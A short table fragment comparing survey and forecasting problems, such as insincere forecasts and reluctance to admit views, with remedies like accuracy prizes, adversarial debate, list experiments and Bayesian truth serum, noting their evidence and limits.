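| Careless or insincere forecasts | Prizes for accuracy | Yes, among other experts | Honest probabilities score best on average | Can't reward distant forecasts in time |
| Answers made up on the spot | Long debate between opponents | Yes, in small groups with other forecasters | Medians moved little after months of argument | Participants already had strong views |
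| Reluctance to admit a view | List experiment | Apparently not | Came closer than direct questions to a known vote | Margin of about 12 points with 1,000 people |
| Reluctance to admit a view | Bayesian truth serum | Apparently not | More psychologists admitted misconduct | Hard to tell whether AI researchers' answers become more honest |
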